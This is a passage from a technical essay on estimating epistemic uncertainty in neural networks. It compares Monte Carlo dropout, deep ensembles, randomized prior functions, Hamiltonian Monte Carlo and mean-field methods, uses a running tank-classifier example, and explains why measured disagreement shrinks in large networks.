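where a larger l means that the prior expects smaller weights. On this reading, everyone who trained a network with dropout and weight decay had been doing variational inference without knowing it. Gal and Ghahramani identified the model behind it as a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested a digit classifier on twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The classifier labeled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Around the changes in label, the probability of a class could vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between individual passes. On ten regression datasets, dropout assigned higher probability to held-out data than an earlier variational method and another Bayesian method did. On one of these datasets, training took 95 seconds, or 276 including the search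 for settings, compared with 220 for the other Bayesian method. The probability assigned to held-out data depends on the accuracy of the average prediction and the choice of noise level as well as the spread of samples, so it is only indirect evidence about the posterior.

#### A spread that data do not shrink

Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout samples need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) state this as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty, training on many copies of a dataset leads to the same distribution of samples as training on the dataset once, because the loss averages over examples and duplicates don't change an average. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but a real posterior would narrow with every copy, since each one counts as new evidence.

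When dropout is applied to the two inputs of the tank network, the variance of the output over the masks does not separate the case that the data leave open from the cases they settle. If each input is kept with probability 1/2 and the network is trained with squared error and no weight decay, the best weights are 2/3 each. The four masks then give the weight pairs (0, 0), (2/3, 0), (0, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3), which include the brightness rule and the shape rule. The output has a variance of 0.22 for the sunny American tank and for every training photograph, whether there are ten photographs or ten thousand. The signs of the outputs separate the cases better, because no two masks give a training photograph opposite signs. Weight decay set by Gal and Ghahramani's formula for λ doesn't help, because the 1/N in the formula weakens the penalty as the data grow. The weights then get larger and, in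 this network, the spread increases slightly.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replied in defence of dropout in *Concrete Dropout*. They agreed that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy", because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They therefore made the rate a trained parameter. If p is the probability of dropping a unit, each layer's penalty KL(q ‖ prior) contains the term −K·H(p), where K is the number of units that feed into the layer and H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. This term pulls the rate towards 0.5. The whole penalty is divided by N, so with more data the fit to the labels dominates and pushes the rate towards zero. Training needs gradients, which an on/off switch doesn't have, so they replaced the switch with a number between 0 and 1 that usually lies close to one end.

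On noisy points from a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 with ten points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The spread of the samples also fell. Osband and colleagues acknowledged that learned rates improve the approximation, but noted that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how far it remains from exact inference.

Learned rates address the problem raised by the lemma, but they don't fix the tank network. With one shared rate, more photographs push the rate to zero, and the variance vanishes for both the sunny American tank and the training photographs. The exact posterior would keep the variance at 2 for the sunny American tank and shrink it only for the training photographs. A large network has far more masks and a separate rate for each layer, so it need not fail this badly, but the rates still give only coarse control over which inputs the samples disagree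 about.

Many users of Monte Carlo dropout don't learn the dropout rate. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes the method as easy to implement and requiring little computation. It uses a rate of 12.5%, chosen by grid search because it maximized accuracy. That rate may be good for classifying spectra, but it also largely determines how uncertain the classifier appears.

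#### Is it variational inference at all?

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a flaw in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation. Dropout's q puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each mask, but a normal prior gives any finite set probability zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then undefined, so strictly there is no objective for dropout to minimize. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution, and Gal's thesis had instead put the prior on a grid.

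Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same limit once one subtracts a constant that grows to infinity. Dropout training follows the gradients of this limit, so the algorithm can still be used, but it loses its usual guarantee because the limit isn't a proper divergence. They left open whether minimizing it yields a sensible approximation. They found a more serious problem with a variant that multiplies units by normally distributed noise, whose prior generally leaves no valid posterior to approximate.

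Le Folgoc and colleagues went further and called dropout "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is a single bell curve. Dropout replaced it with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate points, none of which was the true model, so the true model had probability zero. Each point is the same trained weight vector with a different subset of its entries set to zero. The masks therefore create the many peaks that Gal and Ghahramani had noted in q, whether or not the posterior has more than one peak.

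Giving the exact true weights zero probability is a less serious objection, because any finite collection of networks does this and can still make useful predictions. Where the samples lie matters more for ambiguity. If the dropout masks determine their positions, the samples include rival hypotheses only when switching off units happens to produce them.

### Deep ensembles

The simplest method is a *deep ensemble*, which trains K networks separately on the same data from different random starting weights and treats each trained network as one posterior sample. It needs no new derivations or tuning, but training takes K times as much compute, and using the ensemble requires storing and running K networks.

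Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are Bayesian. Jordahn and colleagues set out the case in favour. If the training loss is −ln p(D, θ), each network ends at a peak of the posterior, and an ensemble of K networks is an approximate posterior with probability 1/K on each peak. A network's posterior has many peaks, and an ensemble can reach several of them, whereas the bell-curve methods describe the region around one. The case against is that equal probabilities ignore how much probability surrounds each peak, and that the networks differ because of their starting weights and training procedure. Osband and colleagues add that ordinary ensembles have no effective way to include a prior.

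The tank network gives some support to both sides. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior and training uses no weight decay, each update changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. Its variance across networks is therefore 2, exactly as in the posterior. But interpreting each network as a posterior peak requires weight decay, which acts as the prior. With even a little weight decay, training to convergence gives every network the same weights, about 1/2 each, so they all agree about the sunny American tank. Larger networks have many peaks, so training leaves more disagreement among them.

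Farquhar thinks the argument over the label is unhelpful. The principles that justify exact Bayesian inference classify methods only as rational or not rational, and every practical approximation is classified as not rational. He would judge an approximate posterior by how well it performs on tasks that depend on the behaviour one wants from it.

#### Randomized prior functions

Osband and colleagues proposed a small change that supplies the missing prior. For each member of the ensemble:

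1. Make a noisy copy of the training data, for example by resampling the examples or adding noise to the labels.
2. Create a second network with random weights and freeze it. This is the member's *prior function*.
3. Train the first network so that the sum of the two networks' outputs fits the noisy data.
4. Use the sum for all predictions.

Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel the prior function, and the members agree. Elsewhere the data don't constrain it, so the random differences between prior functions remain. In the tank network, each frozen part keeps its own w₁ − w₂, so weight decay on the trainable part no longer removes the disagreement. Osband and colleagues proved that the procedure draws exact posterior samples for linear models with normally distributed noise and the matching penalty, but there is no such proof for deep networks.

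The motivating case for prior functions was an agent that learns by trial and error and has never received a reward. An ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. With prior functions, some members predict a reward in those places, which gives the agent a reason to explore them. Each member needs an additional untrained network. However, the disagreement can only be as relevant as the random functions that produce it, and random networks may not differ in the features a person cares about, such as the shape of a tank.

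### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* doesn't assume any shape for the posterior. It treats −ln p(D, θ) as a landscape whose valleys are the probable weights, and rolls a ball through it:

1. Start from some setting of the weights and give the ball a random push.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, each of which uses the slope of the landscape computed from the entire training set.
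3. Accept the end point as the next sample, or stay put, with a probability that corrects for the errors of the simulation.
4. Repeat, discarding the early part of the run.

Step 3 uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, so the evidence cancels. The method samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, though it may take impractically long to cross from one valley to another. It requires an enormous amount of computation. Jordahn and colleagues cite an experiment from 2021 as the largest of its kind, with more than 60 million passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Ordinary training on such data takes a few hundred passes. Other researchers have since questioned whether even those runs explored the whole posterior. The method's main use for neural networks is as a reference for measuring how close methods that need less computation come to the exact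 posterior.

### What is practical for large networks

| Method | Training | Drawing one sample | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | A mean and a spread for every weight | Draw each weight independently | Twice the parameters, noisy gradients |
| Laplace approximation | One ordinary network, then its curvature | Draw weights around the trained ones | The curvature matrix, unless cut down to the last layer or the diagonal |
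| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | Draw a mask | One pass per sample |
| Deep ensemble | K networks | Pick one | K times the training and storage |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | None beyond the sampling itself | Simulate many steps | Passes through the full training set at every step |

It seems natural to combine the methods that need less computation by placing a bell curve around each member of a deep ensemble, so that the samples cover several peaks of the posterior and their surroundings. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on two datasets of photographs, one of film-review sentences and one of molecules. They trained each kind of network thirty times and built ensembles of up to twenty members. To model the region around each member, they used last-layer Laplace, a more flexible version of it, and SWAG, which continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a bell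 curve to the weights it passes through.

For a single network, the added spread clearly helped. Among five methods ranked from 1 (best) to 5 by the probability they assigned to the correct answers on test data, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the plain network 4.6. With twenty networks, the order reversed, and plain ensembles averaged 2.2 and SWAG 3.1. Monte Carlo dropout and IVON, a recent variational method, showed much the same pattern, except for dropout on the sentence and molecule data.

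Those results favour plain ensembles when there is enough compute to train ten or twenty networks. With only one training run, the practical options are dropout, if the network was trained with it, and last-layer Laplace or SWAG, which start from already trained weights. SWAG needed another 25 to 100 passes through the data in these experiments, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for the largest models. However, the test data resembled the training data. On data from other sources, the ensembles with added spread did slightly better than plain ones, and a picture of an American tank in sunshine is closer to that case.

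## Whether approximate posteriors contain the rival hypotheses

Posterior samples can reveal that the sunny American tank is ambiguous only if some samples follow the shape rule and others follow the brightness rule. One of the two rules can be missing from the samples for several reasons.

The prior may give a rival hypothesis almost no weight, for example when it favours brightness by 999 to 1. A better sampling method won't help with that.

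The approximate posterior may cover only networks near one solution. For example, a bell curve centered on a network that classifies by brightness produces many slightly different networks that also classify by brightness, even when networks that classify by shape are just as probable under the exact posterior.

Samples may also differ in their weights but compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output for any input. A layer of 50 units can be reordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways without changing the function. An ensemble whose members are far apart in weight space may therefore contain only one hypothesis.

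In each case the estimated mutual information is close to zero, just as it would be if the data had settled the question.

### A reference posterior for image classifiers

To check an approximate posterior directly, researchers need samples that closely follow the exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, produced such samples for a 20-layer image classifier with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The experiment used 512 specialized processors and took more than 60 million passes through a training set of 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used the whole training set because slopes estimated from small batches would have biased the samples. They ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720.

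To find out whether the chains had explored the same posterior, they compared the variation across all the chains with the variation within each. A ratio near 1 means one chain varies about as much as all of them together. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, but it was very large for some weights. The chains were in different regions of weight space and still made similar predictions, as one would expect if many weight settings compute nearly the same function.

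That result gives only limited assurance about ambiguity, because the test images resemble the training images, and hypotheses that fit the training data should mostly agree on them anyway. The ratio doesn't show whether every chain would include the same rival hypotheses for a new kind of input. Izmailov and colleagues also concede that most of the posterior probability could, in theory, lie in a region that none of their chains reached.

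For some test images, the chain did move back and forth between samples that gave the correct label a probability near 1 and samples that gave it a probability near 0. This is close to the two-hypothesis example, but in a real network. One suggested explanation is that a broad prior over weights favours confident networks, and the training data don't count against confidence when the network can fit them perfectly.

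They then used the samples as a reference for methods that need less computation, comparing predictions on two measures. *Agreement* is the share of test images for which two methods' averaged predictions have the same most probable class. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions. The stochastic-gradient samplers in the table add noise to ordinary training steps on small batches and collect the weights as training proceeds. The stronger version also uses momentum and a learning rate that repeatedly falls and jumps back up. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur.

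| Method | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 | 70.9% |
| Stronger stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 | 76.4% |
| Basic stochastic-gradient sampler | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 | 77.0% |
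| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 | 71.0% |

Deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference did. They were about as close as the basic sampler. All the methods were much further from the reference on corrupted images, where the training data constrain predictions less.

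However, both measures compare averaged predictions, so they can't show whether the samples behind the averages disagree as they should. For the sunny American tank, a single network that outputs 0.5 would give the same averaged prediction as an exact posterior split evenly between two confident rules. The total variation between them would be 0, even though the mutual information would be 0 for the network and 0.693 nats for the exact posterior.

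Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, compared the mutual information from ensembles of 1,024 networks with that from a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference, though only for small networks that classify points in a plane. The average error of plain ensembles over a region ten times as wide as the training region was three to seven times the error within the training region. A new form of dropout, which switches between two trained sets of weights, reduced the error by 3% to 18%, but ensembles with ordinary dropout did worse than plain ones.

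The order changed on CIFAR-10, where Balabanov and colleagues found 94.1% agreement with the published reference samples for an ensemble of 50 dropout networks and 92.5% for a plain ensemble. The dropout ensemble was about as close to the reference as the reference chains were to one another. But they had tuned the dropout rates to match the reference, which is possible only for networks that have one.

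#### More samples around each solution

Experiments by Jordahn and colleagues in 2025 give little support to the idea that sampling around each solution in an ensemble supplies missing rivals. On familiar test data, large plain ensembles did better than ensembles with a bell curve added around each solution. In a follow-up test on photographs, shrinking the bell curves almost always led the ensembles to assign more probability to the correct answers, so the full spread was too wide, at least for familiar inputs.

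They also fitted the ensemble members' weights to held-out data instead of setting them equal, and the fitted weights came out almost exactly equal. Held-out photographs from the same source can't separate rules that fit that source equally well, so equal weights don't show that the members follow the same rule. A brightness network and a shape network would also get equal weights if the weights were fitted to more of the army's photographs.

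The slight advantage of added spread on data from other sources is also weak evidence about rival hypotheses. Jordahn and colleagues measured how well a method's uncertainty separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, such as house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. A method can detect novelty well without containing two rules that conflict over a new combination of familiar features. Two of their three methods for adding spread also vary only the last layer, leaving each network's features unchanged.

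### Two clusters with a gap between them

Suppose the training data form two separate clusters and the network must predict a number for an input halfway between them. Many curves pass through both clusters but differ in the middle, so a good posterior should give low uncertainty at the clusters and high uncertainty in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two common approximations can't always do this. Their proofs cover fully connected networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

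For a mean-field normal distribution over the weights, take a point r on the straight line between two inputs p and q. If the line passes through the origin of the input space and r is closer to the origin than p and q are, then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

where f is the network's output. The same bound holds if the line runs parallel to one input axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, provided r is closer to the plane than p and q are. For Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs switched on, the limit is stricter. On any line between any two inputs, the variance can't exceed the larger of the variances at the ends. If the variance is 0.01 at two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, it is therefore at most 0.02 on the line between them with the mean-field approximation and at most 0.01 with dropout.

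The proof for dropout is short. The first-layer weights are fixed and the output weights wᵢ vary independently, so

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, a linear function of x, and b is the output bias. Each squared term is flat at zero on one side and rises like a parabola on the other, so it never bends downwards. A sum of such terms with positive coefficients can't bend downwards either, and so can't form a hump between two low points. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would have extra terms, some of them possibly negative, and a hump could appear. The limit comes from the family of distributions alone, so a different prior or longer training can't remove it.

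The exact posterior doesn't have this limit. Foong and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. They compared the mean-field approximation and dropout with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and exact inference for an infinitely wide version of the network. Both references were much more uncertain in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters, while both approximations were equally confident in the two places.

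With two hidden layers, the limit disappears in principle, because both families can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance as closely as one likes over a bounded region. The construction for the mean-field case uses one unit in the second hidden layer to set the mean and another to set the variance. The result fails if dropout also switches off inputs, because the variance then can't be small at both of two inputs with very different average outputs, however deep the network is. The tank network with dropout on its inputs has this problem, and its variance is 0.22 on all its training photographs.

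But training didn't find the good approximations. Measured along a line of 300 points through the two clusters, the approximations' standard deviation in the gap was often about a tenth of the reference value, and extra layers didn't help. When Foong and colleagues started training from settings that already reproduced the right uncertainty, training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly responsible. Farquhar and colleagues argue that depth makes the independence assumption less harmful, but a good approximation helps little if training moves away from it. They used other tests, though, including large image classifiers, where this failure may matter less.

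When a learner picks its own training examples, this failure can make it do worse than picking them at random. On a dataset about ship engines with 14 inputs, Foong and colleagues started each method with five examples and added 50 more where its variance was highest. The infinitely wide network's error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the added examples were chosen at random. The one-layer mean-field network's error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choice, and always predicting the average would have scored about 1. Choosing by the mean-field network's variance had never added an example from the clusters nearest the centre of the data.

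A different approximation may avoid the problem. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a Laplace approximation with a linearized network gave far better uncertainty estimates in the gap, but this method is harder to scale.

The sunny American tank is off the line between the training photographs, so it isn't in this kind of gap. With brightness and shape as coordinates, the training photographs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the new picture is at (1, −1). The bounds for one-layer networks would cap the uncertainty about a tank of middling brightness and middling shape, but not about this one. The mean-field approximation is overconfident about the sunny American tank because it ignores how w₁ and w₂ vary together, which is a separate problem.

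### Why the reference posterior did badly on corrupted images

On clean CIFAR-10 images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate than the deep ensemble, at 89.6% to 88.5%. On corrupted images, its accuracy fell to 70.9%, six points below the ensemble's. With the most severe pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why it does worse under *covariate shift*, where new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs but the correct label for each input stays the same.

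Their simplest case uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Some pixels near the border are black (zero) in every training image. A fully connected network multiplies these zeros by weights, so those weights don't affect how well it fits the data. If the prior treats the weights as independent, their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sample contains random values for them. When noise makes these pixels nonzero, each sample multiplies the noise by its own random weights and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so the network ignores these pixels.

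The mechanism also works without black pixels, as long as some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set. With an independent normal prior, the posterior over the first layer's weights then stays equal to the prior in the direction given by the sum's coefficients. In the tank network, for example, brightness minus shape is zero in every training photograph, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior variance of 2.

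Because the exact posterior keeps every possibility that the data don't rule out, it can flag the sunny American tank but has poor accuracy on noisy digits. In the tank's case, these possibilities include two rules that a person would want to tell apart. With noisy digits, the posterior also keeps millions of hypotheses about border pixels, which don't matter to a person who can still recognize the digit. Izmailov and colleagues argue that uncertainty shouldn't be high for an image that remains clearly recognizable. That seems right, but a standard prior doesn't specify which differences people regard as irrelevant.

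In a linear model such as the tank network, the random contributions cancel in the average, so the averaged prediction matches that of the most probable weights. In a network with hidden layers they don't cancel, and accuracy falls. On MNIST images with fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. To test the mechanism more directly, Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This noise barely affected an ordinary network but lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

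Deep ensembles are more robust because each member is near a peak of the posterior, where weight decay has pushed the unconstrained weights close to zero. But weight decay also removes the tank networks' disagreement about the sunny American tank. So good accuracy on noisy images, which researchers often count in favour of a method's uncertainty estimates, can come partly from leaving out hypotheses.

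The remedy in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging* has a similar drawback. It replaces the usual prior on the first layer with a normal distribution whose covariance is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. This prior is narrow in any direction where the training inputs don't vary. It made the Bayesian networks much more accurate on most corrupted images. In the tank network, however, it cuts the prior variance of w₁ − w₂ from 2 to 2ε, so the rival rules have almost no prior weight and the disagreement almost disappears.

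Changing the prior to give a particular rival more weight is harder. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comparison, a wide range of prior variances led to similar accuracy, as did three differently shaped priors. The study concluded that the network's architecture affects the prior over functions more than the distribution over weights does. Making shape hypotheses more probable may therefore require changing the network, not just the spread of the prior over its weights.

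### The Shift-MNIST test

An appendix to *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging* comes closer to the tank problem. Izmailov and colleagues altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels revealed the class perfectly. A network could therefore fit the training data by using the digit, the ten pixels or a mixture of both. The ten pixels were unlit in the test images, so only the digit revealed the class. The table shows each method's accuracy on the test images. Networks of this kind normally reach about 98% or more on ordinary MNIST.

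| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, normal prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, covariance prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

The convolutional network evidently relied heavily on the ten pixels. Averaging ten convolutional networks raised accuracy by 24 points, so they must have made different mistakes. An ensemble of ten fully connected networks did no better than one, which suggests that they mostly failed on the same images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than a single network of either type but worse than the convolutional ensemble. A closer approximation to the exact posterior thus did not consistently protect against the shortcut.

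The covariance prior didn't help here. The ten pixels vary widely across the training images, so that prior allows large weights on them. With the fully connected network, the prior also lowered the average log probability of the correct label from −0.60 to −1.15.

These figures don't show whether the posteriors contained both rules, because Izmailov and colleagues reported only the accuracy and log probability of averaged predictions. An accuracy of 64% could come from some samples that use the digits and others that use the pixels, or from samples that all use the same mixture of the two. Mutual information would be high on many images in the first case and could be low in the second. The test set also had no images that put the rules in direct conflict, such as a 7 with the pixels for a 3.

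### Checking what each sample has learned

In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) looked at sampled networks one at a time. The networks classified photographs of places, such as farms. For each network, the researchers generated an image that made a chosen part of it respond as strongly as possible, which gives an idea of the features the network has learned.

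In one example, only four of ten sampled networks correctly labelled a photograph of a farm. The photograph had no animals in it, but the artificial images for the other six networks contained shapes like farm animals. When Grinwald and colleagues pasted in a tiny sheep from another photograph, all ten networks labelled it a farm. Six of the networks apparently depended on animals, while the other four could use other features of the scene. This is a disagreement between rules that a person can understand, although the example is only one photograph.

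They also measured how much the artificial images differed between samples. Monte Carlo dropout at commonly used rates produced more varied features than a mixture of Gaussians around ten separately trained networks, which is surprising if one expects dropout to stay near a single solution. This variety correlated strongly with the uncertainty of the predictions. However, samples whose features look different don't necessarily follow conflicting rules. Accuracy also fell from 55.7% at a dropout rate of 5% to 51.7% at 25%.

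A direct test would train networks on data that fit two known rules, test each posterior sample on images where the rules conflict, and count how many samples follow each rule. A long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run could supply the expected proportions for a small network. Shift-MNIST has suitable training data but no count over samples. The farm example examines individual samples, but its training data was not designed to fit two particular rules. None of these experiments, including those by Jordahn and colleagues (2025), combines such training data with a count over samples.

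## Why measured disagreement shrinks in large or fully trained networks

An ensemble can show no disagreement even when the training data are consistent with two rules, because each network has learned both rules and averages them before giving its answer. Every network then gives the sunny American tank a probability near 0.5 of being Soviet, so the mutual information is close to zero, as it is for a fair coin. Large size and long training can both push networks toward this averaging, although the measured mutual information also falls for other reasons.

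### Less disagreement in larger networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested the common expectations that average mutual information falls as the training set grows and that it rises with the number of parameters, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They used networks with two hidden layers and drew samples either from ensembles of ten networks or from Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes and a dropout rate of 0.5.

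On MNIST digits, more data lowered the mutual information, as expected, but so did more parameters, which should have raised it. On CIFAR-10 photographs, neither expectation held throughout. The highest values lay along a ridge that ran from small networks with few training images to large networks with many. Large networks with few images should have had the highest mutual information, but theirs was low. This is the "hole" of the title. Poor accuracy doesn't explain it, since for any given training set the larger networks were somewhat more accurate than the smaller ones.

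An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks, a standard type of image classifier, showed a similar pattern when trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Its mutual information rose with more training data up to about 1,000 images, then fell. With large training sets, misclassified images had higher mutual information than correctly classified ones, but with small training sets the two groups had similar mutual information.

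Fellaji and Pennerath then checked whether mutual information could separate house numbers from the CIFAR-10 photographs. For large networks trained on few images, it did worse than chance because it was lower on average for the house numbers than for the photographs. It also failed for small networks trained on many images, and they could not explain why. Large networks with large training sets detected the house numbers well, so mutual information can still rank inputs usefully when its average is low. These experiments tested only the detection of novel inputs, and none of the test inputs was ambiguous by design.

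Mutual information doesn't necessarily rise with the number of parameters. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that extra weights can widen the posterior without adding any disagreement. For example, a hidden ReLU unit with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2 contributes 4x for positive x. Two units whose weights all equal √2 contribute 2x each, which gives the same total. The squared weights sum to 8 in both cases, so weight decay penalizes both arrangements equally. The same holds for uneven splits, where one unit has weights of 2√c and contributes any share c of the total, and the other unit contributes the rest.

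If a network has more units than the function requires, its posterior stays spread over all these splits no matter how much data arrives. The splits all give the same predictions, so the mutual information is zero. Rügamer counts this spread as epistemic uncertainty that the usual measures miss, and argues that the variance of the weights can capture it. His exact results cover networks with one hidden layer. For detecting ambiguity, however, it is better to leave this spread out, because no label depends on how the function is split among the units.

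Redundant weights explain why mutual information need not rise with network size, but not why it falls. Width alone doesn't make it fall. Foong and colleagues used exact inference for an infinitely wide network as one of their references, and its predictions were still far more uncertain between two clusters of data than at the clusters.

### Averaging inside a wide network

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) discusses a possible explanation by Andreas Kirsch for why disagreement shrinks in large networks. His hypothesis, *implicit ensembling*, is that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller sub-models within it. Two such averages differ less than two single sub-models do, because averaging cancels out much of the variation.

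The arithmetic is easiest to see in an ensemble whose members are themselves small ensembles, each of which outputs only the average of its M networks' predictions. Suppose each network independently gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The table assumes a very large number of members, so it leaves out sampling error. Entropies are in nats.

| Networks averaged in each member | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
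|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.509 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.660 | 0.033 |

The networks have no more information about the tank in the last row than in the first. The averaging has only moved their disagreement into the expected entropy, where it can be mistaken for randomness in the labels.

Kirsch demonstrated this effect with explicit ensembles of ensembles and found a similar decline in single networks as they became wider. He also extracted differing sub-models from large trained networks and recovered disagreement among them, as one would expect if the final average had been hiding it. However, searching for sub-models that differ can also create disagreement, as dropout masks can, so the recovered values need checking on inputs whose ambiguity is known.

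A wide network need not behave like an average. If it divides the sum of M independent contributions by M, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but if it divides by √M, the variance stays the same as M grows. The usual prior for infinitely wide networks uses the √M scaling, so exact inference with that prior can stay uncertain. Implicit ensembling is therefore a claim about trained networks that has to be tested experimentally.

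### Pairs of values that a few samples can't produce

Christensen and colleagues add an explanation based on how disagreement is estimated. With only N posterior samples, some combinations of expected entropy and mutual information can't occur, whatever the networks predict.

Suppose every sample assigns probability 1 to one class, so the expected entropy is zero. With two classes, five samples can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, giving a mutual information of 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. If one hypothesis in a hundred assigns probability 1 to the other class, the exact posterior also has zero expected entropy, but its mutual information is 0.056 nats, which five samples cannot reproduce.

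Values between the splits require at least one undecided sample. Let N − 1 samples be certain of the same class, while the remaining one gives another class a probability of s. With h for the entropy of a two-way split, this gives

expected entropy = h(s)/N

predictive entropy = h(s/N)

As s goes from 0 to 1, these formulas trace a curve from a unanimous vote to a single dissenter, and similar curves connect the other splits. No pair can have more mutual information than these curves allow. Since h(s) is at most ln 2, the expected entropy along the curves never exceeds ln(2)/N, which is 0.139 nats for five samples and 0.069 for ten.

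The restriction is tightest for confident predictions. With ten samples, mutual information makes up 65% of the predictive entropy at s = 0.5, 29% at s = 0.01 and only 23% at s = 0.001. These shares are the largest possible for any ten samples with the same predictive entropy. The expected entropy must therefore exceed the mutual information when networks become so confident that even the least certain sample is almost certain.

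For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that these curves are the true boundary. If two samples are both undecided, shifting a little probability from one to the other can lower their combined entropy without changing their average. So at the lowest expected entropy for a given average, at most one sample is undecided. For more than two classes, the boundary is a conjecture supported by their simulations and trained networks. The limit of ln(2)/N on the curves themselves holds for any number of classes.

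They also trained image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 to 41 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding out three classes of each dataset as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, expected entropy and mutual information both fell, and mutual information's share of predictive entropy dropped to about 20% for the largest. Accuracy and detection of the held-out classes both improved. But expected entropy often detected those classes better than mutual information did, which is unexpected if only mutual information measures what the networks don't know.

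Larger ensembles raised the share of mutual information again. Part of that increase only removes the known bias of small samples. To correct for the bias, Christensen and colleagues used the *jackknife*, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn:

corrected value = N × (estimate from all N samples) − (N − 1) × (average of the leave-one-out estimates)

This correction cancels the part of the error proportional to 1/N without running the networks again. With it, average mutual information mostly stopped growing with N, so the extra networks had added little real disagreement. The correction can still fail when samples are few and nearly certain.

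Christensen and colleagues say that the boundary is not the only cause of the collapse. It limits the share of mutual information, but it doesn't explain why larger networks are more confident. The boundary matters when nearly all the samples agree, so it doesn't prevent disagreement about the sunny American tank, where ten samples can split evenly between a confident brightness rule and a confident shape rule.

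### Training that removes the spread

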